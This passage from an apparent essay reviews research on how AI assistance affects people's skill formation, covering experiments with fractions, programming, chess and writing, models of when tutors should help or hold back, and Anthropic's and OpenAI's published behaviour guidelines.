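At both ages, children condemned the mother who helped her baby reach the tools, so they did not simply approve of anyone who advanced another person's goal. Approval of the mother who blocked the dangerous goal developed later. The four-year-olds at the museum rated her only a little above the midpoint of 2.5, while the five-year-olds clearly approved.

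Tompkins and Powell offer two explanations for the difference. The baby cried when the mother carried it away, and younger children may have judged her by its distress. They may also have failed to imagine the injury she prevented, which the story never showed. Both problems could arise when a helper refuses to give an answer, because the learner's disappointment is obvious and the benefit comes later, if at all. A lost chance to learn is probably harder to picture than a cut finger, so children may take longer to approve of that kind of refusal.

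Children were also less sure when they had to judge the danger alone. In another story, the baby wanted to play with balloons, and nobody said whether the mother thought them safe. Children who thought balloons were safe praised the mother who helped and criticised the one who didn't. At the museum, the 16 children who thought balloons were unsafe rated both mothers close to the midpoint. Tompkins and Powell suggest that these children knew how little they understood about danger, and that the mother's behaviour made them doubt their own view. Only 13 children in the online group thought balloons were unsafe, too few to show whether this uncertainty fades by age five.

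## What happens to people's skills when AI assistants help them?

AI assistants can give users direct help with almost any question as soon as they ask. In the three-way calculation, direct help gives the learner the most today but no skill for later encounters. To test whether this happens with AI, researchers have given some people an assistant, taken it away and then measured how well they perform without it. People's performance with the assistant doesn't show whether they gained any skill, because the assistant may have done the work.

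### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The other group worked alone. Anyone who entered a wrong answer then saw the right one.

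The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the same three problems alone. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor mistakes affected their pay. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
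|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were reliable except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI. People with AI who were bad at fractions could pass this check by asking the assistant. The second experiment checked everyone's ability before the assistant appeared, and the gap was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

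A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of the gap comes from people giving up. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used AI solved 71% in the first experiment and 79% in the second, while the others solved 83% in both.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder. In the terms used for the toys, this raises the cost of exploring. Children who got help they hadn't asked for also chose easier puzzles afterwards. But these adults could decide whether to ask, so they had less reason to take the help as a judgment of their ability. They may simply have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this in the second experiment by taking a sidebar away from the other group too, but it held only solutions people had already seen, so few would have missed it.

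Results also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who ignored the assistant solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so that use may not have caused the later differences. For example, someone in a hurry might both ask for answers and skip problems later.

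### Programmers learning a new library

Most adults will rarely need to divide fractions by hand, but programmers regularly have to learn new tools. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to finish as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

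According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

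The assistant didn't reliably save time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
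|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

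The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over all the work. The assistant taught the people who asked about concepts, but they still did the task themselves.

These groups are tiny, and the one with the highest average has two people. Better programmers may also have asked better questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, counts this one among several that randomised access to AI but only observed how people used it. The trial is therefore good evidence that access lowered quiz scores, but much weaker evidence that asking for explanations would have prevented lower scores among the people who didn't ask.

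### Three months of chess

In a longer trial, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 chess students for 12 weeks and varied how they got AI help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, describes the two versions of the training. Both gave tips automatically at key moments, and one also let students press a button for more help at any time.

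Students who could press a button for help improved by 30%, and those who couldn't improved by 64%. Both groups had the same AI tips, so the trial shows that adding help on request made the training much less effective. It doesn't compare training with AI to training without it.

Students with the button did better during training games, but their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 by the last. The learning losses came from asking for help in positions that were hard but within the student's ability. Asking about trivial or far too difficult positions did little harm. This makes sense if people gain skill by succeeding without help, since a student learns little from an easy success and would probably have failed in the hardest positions.

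Students with the button also played 24% fewer games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have cut the 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and the other 19 would have to come from learning less per game.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students said in interviews that relying on the button would hurt their learning, yet they pressed it when a position got difficult. Stronger players overused it too. The button did less harm to the learning of students who had spent more time on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar students without it. A learner's request for help is therefore a poor guide to what is best for them, even when they understand the trade-off.

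Some of the same researchers had found a similar loss in school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 for practice problems. Students with the ordinary version solved more of those problems, but on a later exam without GPT-4 they scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than others. A version that gave hints written by teachers reduced the harm.

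### Putting a price on help

If people ask for help too often because it is easy to get, charging for it should make them ask less and learn more. Wu, Belem and colleagues tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) with 124 adults, who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again.

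Each puzzle was worth one point, or 15 cents in the first two stages. In the middle stage, people in two of the groups could pay to see the correct position of one randomly chosen object. The price was 0.1 points for one group and 0.18 for the other.

| Group | Average number of requests | Increase in objects correctly placed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No help available | – | 1.95 |
| Help at 0.18 points | 3.33 | 1.66 |
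| Help at 0.1 points | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The groups improved in the order one would expect if cheap help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in help requests between the two prices met only a lenient statistical standard, as did the difference in improvement between the cheap-help and no-help groups. The prices were only about a cent apart, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. By the final stage, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who'd had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none.

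Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more time thinking before they asked for help improved more, whereas the number of requests didn't predict improvement. According to their model, each extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute stage was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions afterwards. The estimate's margin of error only just excludes zero, and people who like puzzles might both think for longer and learn faster. If the effect is real, asking early harms learning more than asking late, because it replaces more of the learner's own reasoning.

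The study also found that people did worse alone than their performance with AI suggested. A teacher or employer who sees only assisted work could therefore not notice that someone lacks a skill until the assistant is gone.

### When AI help improves skill

Some trials found the opposite. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) reports that practising with AI made people better at writing cover letters without it. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear writing. Some then practised rewriting a letter alone, some practised with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles, and some didn't practise.

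People who had practised with the AI tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on a new letter, written without AI, than people who had practised alone, and the advantage was just as large a day later. They had also put in less effort, typing only about a quarter as much during practice. The practical benefit looks smaller. When other people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they picked writers who had practised with AI 54% of the time and those who had practised alone 50% of the time.

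One reason for the different result is that practising on their own taught people very little about writing cover letters. A day later, they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised, so the AI tool had little useful practice to replace. In the logic-puzzle study, by contrast, people who never asked for help almost doubled their speed at placing objects correctly.

People also learned from the AI's output. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the tool had revised improved as much as those who practised with the tool. A rewritten letter shows how to apply the principles, especially to someone who has just learned them, but the answer "5/16" doesn't show how to multiply fractions. Doing a task for someone can therefore teach them if the finished work shows how it was done.

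A third experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with personal feedback from professional editors. People who used the tool scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on a later test, but their letters were no more likely to get them an interview. The scores may favour the tool because they measured how well the letters followed the same five principles that the tool applied.

Ordinary chatbots can improve learning too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. All could use the web, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI. On a test without AI, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their unaided essays were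 clearer and more relevant. Up to a third of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often.

These students had good reason to learn, because each correct answer earned them a lottery ticket, whereas the people solving fractions got the same pay however well they did. Students with AI spent about as long on the topic as the others, but they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, they might have finished early and done something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. They also found almost no gain among students with the lowest grades, so access to AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

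The students used AI most often to explain concepts. On a test a week later, those who had used it mainly in this way scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than students without AI, while those who had mainly had it do their work scored 0.19 higher. Neither difference was statistically reliable by itself, so the scores are weak evidence that one approach was better.

Contractor and Reyes set their results beside 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This average offers little reassurance to someone using an ordinary chatbot, because many of the gains came from systems or lessons designed for teaching. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

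### People who only want the task done

Doing worse without an assistant is a problem only for someone who will have to work without one. In the three-way calculation, direct help was best when the learner would face the task again at most once. The people solving fractions knew they would have the assistant for some of the problems, so they had some reason to expect others without it. But they didn't know when they would lose it, and mistakes didn't affect their pay. Asking for answers was therefore a reasonable choice, although it left them less prepared for the last three problems.

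For someone who needs a single letter translated, the quality of the translation and the time saved matter more than how well they would do on a later language test. AI can do well by this standard. Shen and Tamkin cite one study in which programmers with AI finished a task 55.5% faster, and another in which call-centre workers with AI resolved 15% more customer issues.

Someone who expects always to have an assistant may still need the skill to check its work. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind at finding errors. For them, a future encounter includes any occasion when they have to notice a mistake in the assistant's code, even if it writes every line. How much the lost skill matters depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how serious they are.

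### How long the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the assistant, as did Shen and Tamkin, so their results can't show whether the losses lasted until the next day. People might need only a few more problems to get used to working alone again. A programmer who scored badly on the quiz might also learn the library quickly once a project required it.

The chess trial is stronger evidence of a lasting loss, because the gap between the groups remained when the researchers tested them again weeks after training. But the gains can last too, for at least a day in the cover-letter experiment and a week in the undergraduate experiment.

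Most of the longer-term evidence doesn't come from randomized trials. PPC Land reports on a working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils for 30 months. They found that AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI had done it for them. These results resemble those of the shorter trials, but pupils who were losing interest in school might both hand their homework to AI and do worse in exams.

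*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc) describes a semester-long classroom experiment with 57 students. Students with AI took part more in class and felt more confident than those without it, but the experiment found no difference in exam results. With so few students, it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in those results.

Most of these trials studied people acquiring a skill, not losing one they already had. Contractor and Reyes cite an observational study of doctors who perform endoscopies, whose results were consistent with a loss of skill after routine use of AI. A trial with beginners can't show how quickly an experienced doctor's skill would fade, because the doctor has had years of practice.

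### How often AI models step in

An assistant's effect also depends on what it offers when the learner hasn't asked for anything specific. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Assistants Overassist*, using a small language model as a simulated student that wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 math, coding and brain-teaser problems. Another model, acting as the teacher, read the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could either wait for more or step in once with a message.

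The four models that acted as teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, while Gemini 3 Flash stepped in on far fewer of them.

The researchers also asked 25 people to act as teachers in the same way. The table compares these people with the models on 30 brain teasers.

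| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 24% | 74% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 14% | 5% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution away | 45% | 30% |

People sometimes stepped in just to tell the student that its reasoning was good, which the models never did. People also gave more general hints, or said an approach was wrong without giving the right one.

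The models' behaviour is reasonable if only the current answer matters. Across all 1,500 problems, stepping in turned a wrong answer into a right one 25.5% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 5.4% of the time, and it carried no penalty for the teacher. The model of parents at the museum likewise predicts that the helper should never wait if a learner's own success is worth no more than having someone else complete the task and waiting has any downside.

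The help didn't reliably improve or harm the simulated student's performance on a related problem afterwards. This is little evidence about human learners, because the simulated student had a record of the earlier problem to read but couldn't practise over several weeks or become discouraged. The experiment provides better evidence about how the models help.

The models became much more selective when they could see the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right. They then stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. Much of the unnecessary help therefore came from a lack of information about whether the student would succeed. Waiting would have given the models more of that information, but most stepped in first. The results were similar when Teo and colleagues told the models to step in only if it was truly necessary.

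## How could an assistant decide when to help, teach or hold back?

To choose better than the AI models that acted as teachers, an assistant needs a goal that includes more than the current answer and a way to estimate what the user can do alone.

Designers of tutoring software faced this problem long before chatbots and named it the assistance dilemma. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that learners who get whatever they ask for may succeed without learning, while giving them only questions may leave them stuck with nothing learned. Reviews of the dilemma recommend keeping a last hint that gives the answer, so that a stuck learner can move on.

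Researchers who studied human tutors proposed the contingent shift rule, under which a tutor gives more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. Some tutoring programs followed it before language models existed, including Ecolab, which moved between five levels of help. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the result of the last attempt. But it prescribes the same help for a learner who will face the task every day as for one who will never see it again.

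### Choosing a lesson for a particular learner

The proposal closest to the children's models comes from Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They took their idea partly from the experiment in which children showed Elmo a toy with 20 buttons. Their teacher is a program that picks one demonstration for a simulated learner, and it maximises

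learner's reward after the demonstration − cost of giving the demonstration

The program applies a larger penalty to longer demonstrations. It starts without information about what the learner wants or how far the learner can see, so it estimates both from the learner's moves in a simple grid, using Bayes' rule. It then simulates how such a learner would do in a harder grid after each possible demonstration.

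Suppose an assistant can give a long or a short demonstration, and it values each by the points the learner then earns, minus 3 for the long one or 1 for the short one. A learner who sees far will earn 10 points after either, but a learner who sees only nearby squares will earn 10 after the long one and 4 after the short one. The long demonstration is therefore worth 7 points for both learners, while the short one is worth 9 for the first and 3 for the second. The assistant should choose the short one only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the learner sees far.

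Simulated learners did better with these demonstrations than with ones chosen without regard to the learner, and the advantage grew as the program's picture of the learner became more accurate. The test was easy because the program started with a model of how the learners behave, which nobody has for a human user. The calculation also covers only one task, so it leaves out any benefit a lesson has for later tasks.

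### Saving advice for when it matters

A driver who hears collision warnings every time they park in their own garage may start ignoring all warnings. To address this, earlier decision-theoretic assistants, such as those Horvitz proposed in 1999, used a penalty for interrupting that the designer had to choose. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) instead derives the penalty from what happens when users lose interest.

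Their assistant maximises the number of correct decisions the user makes over time, with later decisions counting slightly less. At each step it either gives advice, which the model assumes is always right, or stays silent. The user follows the advice with a probability called engagement, so

chance of a correct decision with advice = engagement + (1 − engagement) × chance of being right alone

The user's engagement falls when advice is unnecessary and rises when advice prevents a mistake or when the user makes a mistake without it. The assistant can't observe engagement, so it infers it from the user's decisions and plans several steps ahead before choosing what to do.

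In the main simulation, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Each unnecessary message lowers engagement by 30% of its current value. Three garage warnings therefore lower a fully engaged driver's engagement from 1 to about 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the assistant then warns of an unfamiliar danger, this driver has a 54% chance of responding correctly, compared with 100% for a fully engaged driver.

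In one run of 100 decisions, users got 91% right with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In a larger set of simulations with the same settings, the planner's lead over constant advice was only three percentage points (86.6% against 83.6%). When users were right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best plan was to give advice every time. Holding back was worthwhile only when the user hardly ever needed help.

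Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people. The model treats the user's skill as fixed, so it protects their attention but not their competence. The planner gives advice in unfamiliar situations, where a person has the most to learn.

Adding the user's skill to the model would change its recommendations only if there were many future encounters. When the assistant stays silent in an unfamiliar situation, a fully engaged user makes 0.7 fewer correct decisions on average. If each attempt without advice raised the user's later chance of being right alone by two percentage points, the attempt would make up for that loss only if the user later faced at least 35 such decisions without the assistant.

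### Steering people towards what they can learn

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed an assistant that does include learning in its goal. It shares the controls of a vehicle with a student, and it scores each possible path by

learning weight × average learnability + performance weight × task reward

They set both weights to 0.5. Learnability is their estimate of how much a situation can teach the student:

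learnability = expected reward with assistance − expected reward alone

The assistant builds on an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. The assistant compares a few possible paths, takes the first step of the best one and then compares again. It also takes less control where learnability is high, so that students can tell which results come from their own actions.

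The researchers first tested this on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft. Students who practised with this assistance later landed better on their own than those who had practised alone or with other kinds of assistance. They also crashed less while learning than those who practised alone.

They then tested 60 people in a driving simulator, 30 on a race track and 30 on parallel parking. In each task, people practised with the new method, with ordinary shared control in which the computer supplied 80% of the steering, or alone. Everyone drove without assistance before and after practising.

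On the race track, people who had used the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control, but people who practised alone improved even more. The new method did better than practising alone on smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving, and it led to fewer than half as many collisions during practice. In the parking task, the new method helped most clearly when people started from an angle they had not practised, but ordinary shared control was safer during practice.

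These results are encouraging but come from groups of about ten people, who practised for only two laps or four parking attempts. The human experiments also used learnability estimates collected in advance from other novices, so they didn't test whether the assistant could follow one person's progress.

The learnability formula could select the wrong problem when an assistant can do the whole task. Suppose a user working alone would solve an easy problem 90% of the time, a medium one 50% and a hard one 5%. If the assistant solves every problem itself and is right 95% of the time, the gaps between assisted and unassisted success are 5, 45 and 90 percentage points. The formula then selects the hard problem, where the user would learn little. If the assistant gives only a hint, which raises the user's chances to 95%, 85% and 10%, the gaps are 5, 35 and 5 points, and the formula selects the medium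 problem. A chatbot that used this method would therefore have to measure the benefit of hints rather than finished answers.

### When reliance and skill change together

The designs so far cover a single session. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models what happens over many tasks when people rely more on AI because it does better than they do. The model describes the user rather than a policy for the assistant, but it suggests when an assistant should be careful.

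Let S be the user's skill, A the assistant's skill and D the share of tasks the user delegates, all between 0 and 1. Then

change in skill = S(1 − S) × [(1 − D)(1 − S) − f × D × S]

change in delegation = r × D(1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

Here f sets how fast unused skill fades and r sets how fast habits change. In the first equation, working alone raises skill and delegating lowers it. In the second, the squared terms are the user's and the assistant's errors, so delegation rises whenever the assistant's error is smaller.

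If the share of delegated tasks never changed, each user would settle at one level of skill. With f at 2, someone who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54. When delegation can change, there are two stable results. The user becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. The equations give these results for three users when f is 2 and r is 3:

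| Assistant's skill | User's skill at first | Share delegated at first | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | Full skill, nothing delegated |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% | No skill, everything delegated |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10% | No skill, everything delegated |

The user in the first row overtakes the assistant before delegation becomes a habit. The user in the second row also improves for a while, but delegation grows faster, and skill starts to fall before it reaches 0.5. The third user would have become skilled with a weaker assistant, but loses skill with a better one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, more starting points lead to the low-skill state as the assistant improves. Delegation also looks beneficial for longer. For the second user, delegation initially cuts the average error from 0.36 to 0.33.

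This suggests that an assistant should encourage independent work early on, when a few tasks can decide whether a user builds skill or keeps delegating. Limiting delegation would also help. If the second user could never delegate more than 30% of tasks, their skill would overtake the assistant's. They would then delegate less and end up fully skilled.

Huang and Vishnoi don't claim that their numbers describe real people, but they explain how researchers could estimate the values for real people from records of delegated and independent tasks. Their result also depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising will eventually become perfect. Without that assumption, a user might never overtake a good assistant, and delegating everything could give better results for as long as the assistant is available. The total loss of skill is also an extreme case. In a variation where users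 also learn from the assistant's work, they keep half the assistant's skill even when they delegate everything, if that learning is as strong as the forgetting.

### The pull of an easy answer

Users in that model drift into reliance because they look only at current results. But the chess students knew that pressing the help button would hurt their learning, and they pressed it anyway. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, explain such behaviour as a problem of self-control. In their model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays more later. AI makes success more likely for someone unskilled, but only work without AI builds skill. The value of a choice is

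payoff now − self-control weight × (best payoff available now − payoff now)² + later payoff

The middle term depends on what is available, so AI can change a person's choice even if they don't use it. Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI. The short project is worth 1 now, the long one is worth 2 later, and the self-control weight is 1.5.

Without AI, the short project is worth 0.4 and the long one is worth 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.4² = 0.56, so the researcher chooses the long one. AI raises the best immediate payoff to 0.8. Working alone is then worth 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.8² = −0.16 on the long project and 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.4² = 0.16 on the short one. A researcher patient enough to refuse AI to gain skill therefore switches to the short project, which Fudenberg and Levine call "reversal". Less patient researchers use the AI and gain no skill.

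AI can also lead people to gain skill they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the long project is worth 5 and the self-control weight is also 5. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 0.4 × 5 − 5 × 0.4² = 1.2 per period from long projects. A skilled researcher could be certain of getting 1 from the short project, and resisting it would cancel the whole benefit of the long one. The skilled researcher therefore takes the short project and gets 1, which is worse than staying unskilled. With AI, constant temptation lowers the value of staying unskilled to 0.8, so a patient researcher prefers to become skilled.

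This is bad for the researcher, whose value per period has fallen from 1.2 to 1. Researchers become skilled in this case only because AI has made staying unskilled less pleasant. The effect also requires a large delayed reward and a particular range of self-control problems, so it is a reason not to assume that AI always reduces skill, but only a weak reason to expect AI to increase it.

Fudenberg and Levine have not tested the model on people, and they assume that a skilled person works better without AI than with it. That assumption fails for any task on which AI outperforms experts. The reversal result also depends on temptation becoming harder to resist at an increasing rate as it grows. If that condition holds, a "show answer" button may harm a learner who never presses it, and hiding the button would help more than advising people not to use it. Fudenberg and Levine suggest staged access,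 in which people get AI after they have built basic skills.

### What it costs to withhold help

A tutor that hides the answer can lose its users. Hou and colleagues give the example of a study in a university programming course, where half of 885 students switched off the guardrails, the restrictions that stop an AI tutor from giving away solutions. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) reported this study in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*. Their tutor explained concepts but would not write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press "See Solution" for an unrestricted answer.

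Of the 885 students, 50% pressed the button on at least one of three problems and 14% pressed it on all three. They said they wanted help with the problem, were short of time, lacked self-discipline or were curious. Students who pressed it on all three problems averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never pressed it. Those who pressed it on one or two problems scored as well as those who never pressed it, so occasional use doesn't seem to be a sign of a weaker student.

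Probably fewer than half of students would reject a tutor that withholds answers. The teachers had told students they were welcome to use the button, and some used it only out of curiosity. The tutor's explanations were also more helpful than questions alone. But these students could get a solution without leaving the course's software, whereas a student whose tutor refuses can open an ordinary chatbot. Hou and colleagues also describe pupils who had a question-only tutor and went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part.

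To reduce these losses, Hou and colleagues built a tutor that follows the contingent shift rule. They divided each of three programming tasks into the decisions a program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner is stuck on a decision, the tutor first asks about it and points to where the learner can find the answer. If that fails, it adds a specific hint, and then works through a similar but smaller problem. After three failed attempts, it settles that decision and moves on. When the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level.

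They compared this tutor with one that answered every request and one that only asked questions unless the learner gave up or had been stuck for a long time. All three used the same language model, and 131 adults used each tutor for one task.

| | Answered requests | Contingent tutor | Only asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
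| Learner asked the tutor to write something | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Tutor put its own work into the learner's plan or program | 24% | 48% | 9% |
| Tutor gave up the full answer | 60% | 6% | 16% |

People put in more effort with the contingent tutor than with the one that answered requests, and were less frustrated than with the one that only asked questions. They still asked it to do things for them. The low figure for full answers understates how much help the contingent tutor gave, because it could give away an answer one decision at a time. It wrote an average of 25 lines of code per session, compared with 15 for the tutor that answered every request.

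The experiment can't show whether anyone learned more, because Hou and colleagues analysed only people who finished all three tasks and didn't test what people remembered. For designers, the most useful finding may be how to tell when help has worked. Learners often fixed their plan or wrote "it's fine" instead of answering the tutor's question. Whether a message was about the decision in question predicted success, but how much it explained did not. After an off-topic message, the tutor later had to settle 40% of the decisions that were still open, compared with 29% after a message on the right topic.

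### What carries over from children

The models of children's choices include how many times a person will face the task again without help, which none of these designs includes directly. An assistant can often make a reasonable guess at this number. A student with an exam next week will soon have to work alone, while a tourist translating a menu may never need the language again. Someone who asks the same kind of question for the fifth time faces the task often, though they may be content to keep asking.

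An assistant, like a parent, also needs to estimate the learner's competence. Parents at the museum could watch a child struggle with a strap and revise their estimate after each failure. An assistant usually sees only a request, which may come from a beginner or an expert in a hurry. It could ask to see an attempt and then apply the parents' rule for when to take over. This takes more of the user's time, so it makes sense mainly when the user wants to learn.

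Children can also ask what a friend wants, and so can an assistant. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering, of whom 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Suppose that a hint is worth 8 and an answer 4 to the first group, while a hint is worth 2 and an answer 6 to the second. If the assistant can't tell them apart, always giving hints is worth 5.24 on average and always giving answers 4.92. Asking first and giving each person what suits them is worth 7.08, which is 1.84 more than always giving hints. The question is worthwhile unless the user's lost time and annoyance outweigh that gain. Asking once at the start of a session would usually be worthwhile, but asking before every answer might not be.

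A child may leave a friend to struggle because explaining is tiring, which sometimes gives the friend useful practice by accident. An assistant uses some computing power but doesn't get tired, so it has no such reason to hold back. In the three-way example, leaving out the helper's effort makes direct help worth 10 + 2n, instruction 6 + 7.4n and holding back 5.6n. Instruction is now the best choice if the user will face the task at least once more, because explaining takes the assistant almost no extra effort.

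When the helper's cost term is zero, the caring weight also stops mattering. It multiplies the value of every option equally, so an assistant with a small positive weight should make the same choice as one with a large weight. The choice then depends entirely on what the designers count as good for the user. Unlike a child teaching a friend to use a toy, a company may have a conflict of interest in deciding what to count, since users who become independent may stop paying for help.

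### Who should decide how much future skill matters

The three-way calculation gives full weight to every later encounter, but a designer could multiply the benefits from those encounters by a weight, w. With no cost to the helper and n later encounters, direct help is then worth 10 + 2wn and instruction 6 + 7.4wn, so instruction is better when w × n is more than about 0.74. If the user will face the task ten more times, instruction is better at any weight above about 0.07. If they will face it only once more, the weight has to be above about 0.74, so disagreements about the weight matter most for rare tasks.

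Developers who judge an assistant only by how satisfied users are with each answer in effect set the weight on later benefits near zero, because users rate the answer before those benefits arrive. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments with fractions, argue that developers should prioritize long-term competence alongside finishing the current task.

The user has the strongest claim to set the weight, since the user mostly gains or loses by it. Refusing to answer an adult who only wants the task done is the kind of paternalism that overrules a person's goal. But when a problem gets hard, people may choose something different from what they wanted an hour earlier. To respect both preferences, an assistant could let users decide before they start whether they want to learn, and make the setting slightly inconvenient to change midway, which would have suited the chess students.

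Sometimes other people have a stake as well. A teacher has to certify that students can do the work, and a patient may depend on a doctor's ability to notice an AI system's mistake. A school or hospital can reasonably require some practice without AI, even if the student or doctor would rather skip it.

The AI companies' published rules leave room for these arrangements. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. They ask Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic, and to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, for example, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way.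 Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, so it largely leaves the model to decide what counts as appropriate.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. One stated aim of the *Model Spec* (2025) is to deploy models that "empower developers and users". OpenAI's summary adds that models should work to understand users' goals and help them make their own best decisions. The models follow OpenAI's instructions first, then the product developer's, then the user's. A company that builds a tutor for schools can therefore tell the model to give hints first, within OpenAI's limits.

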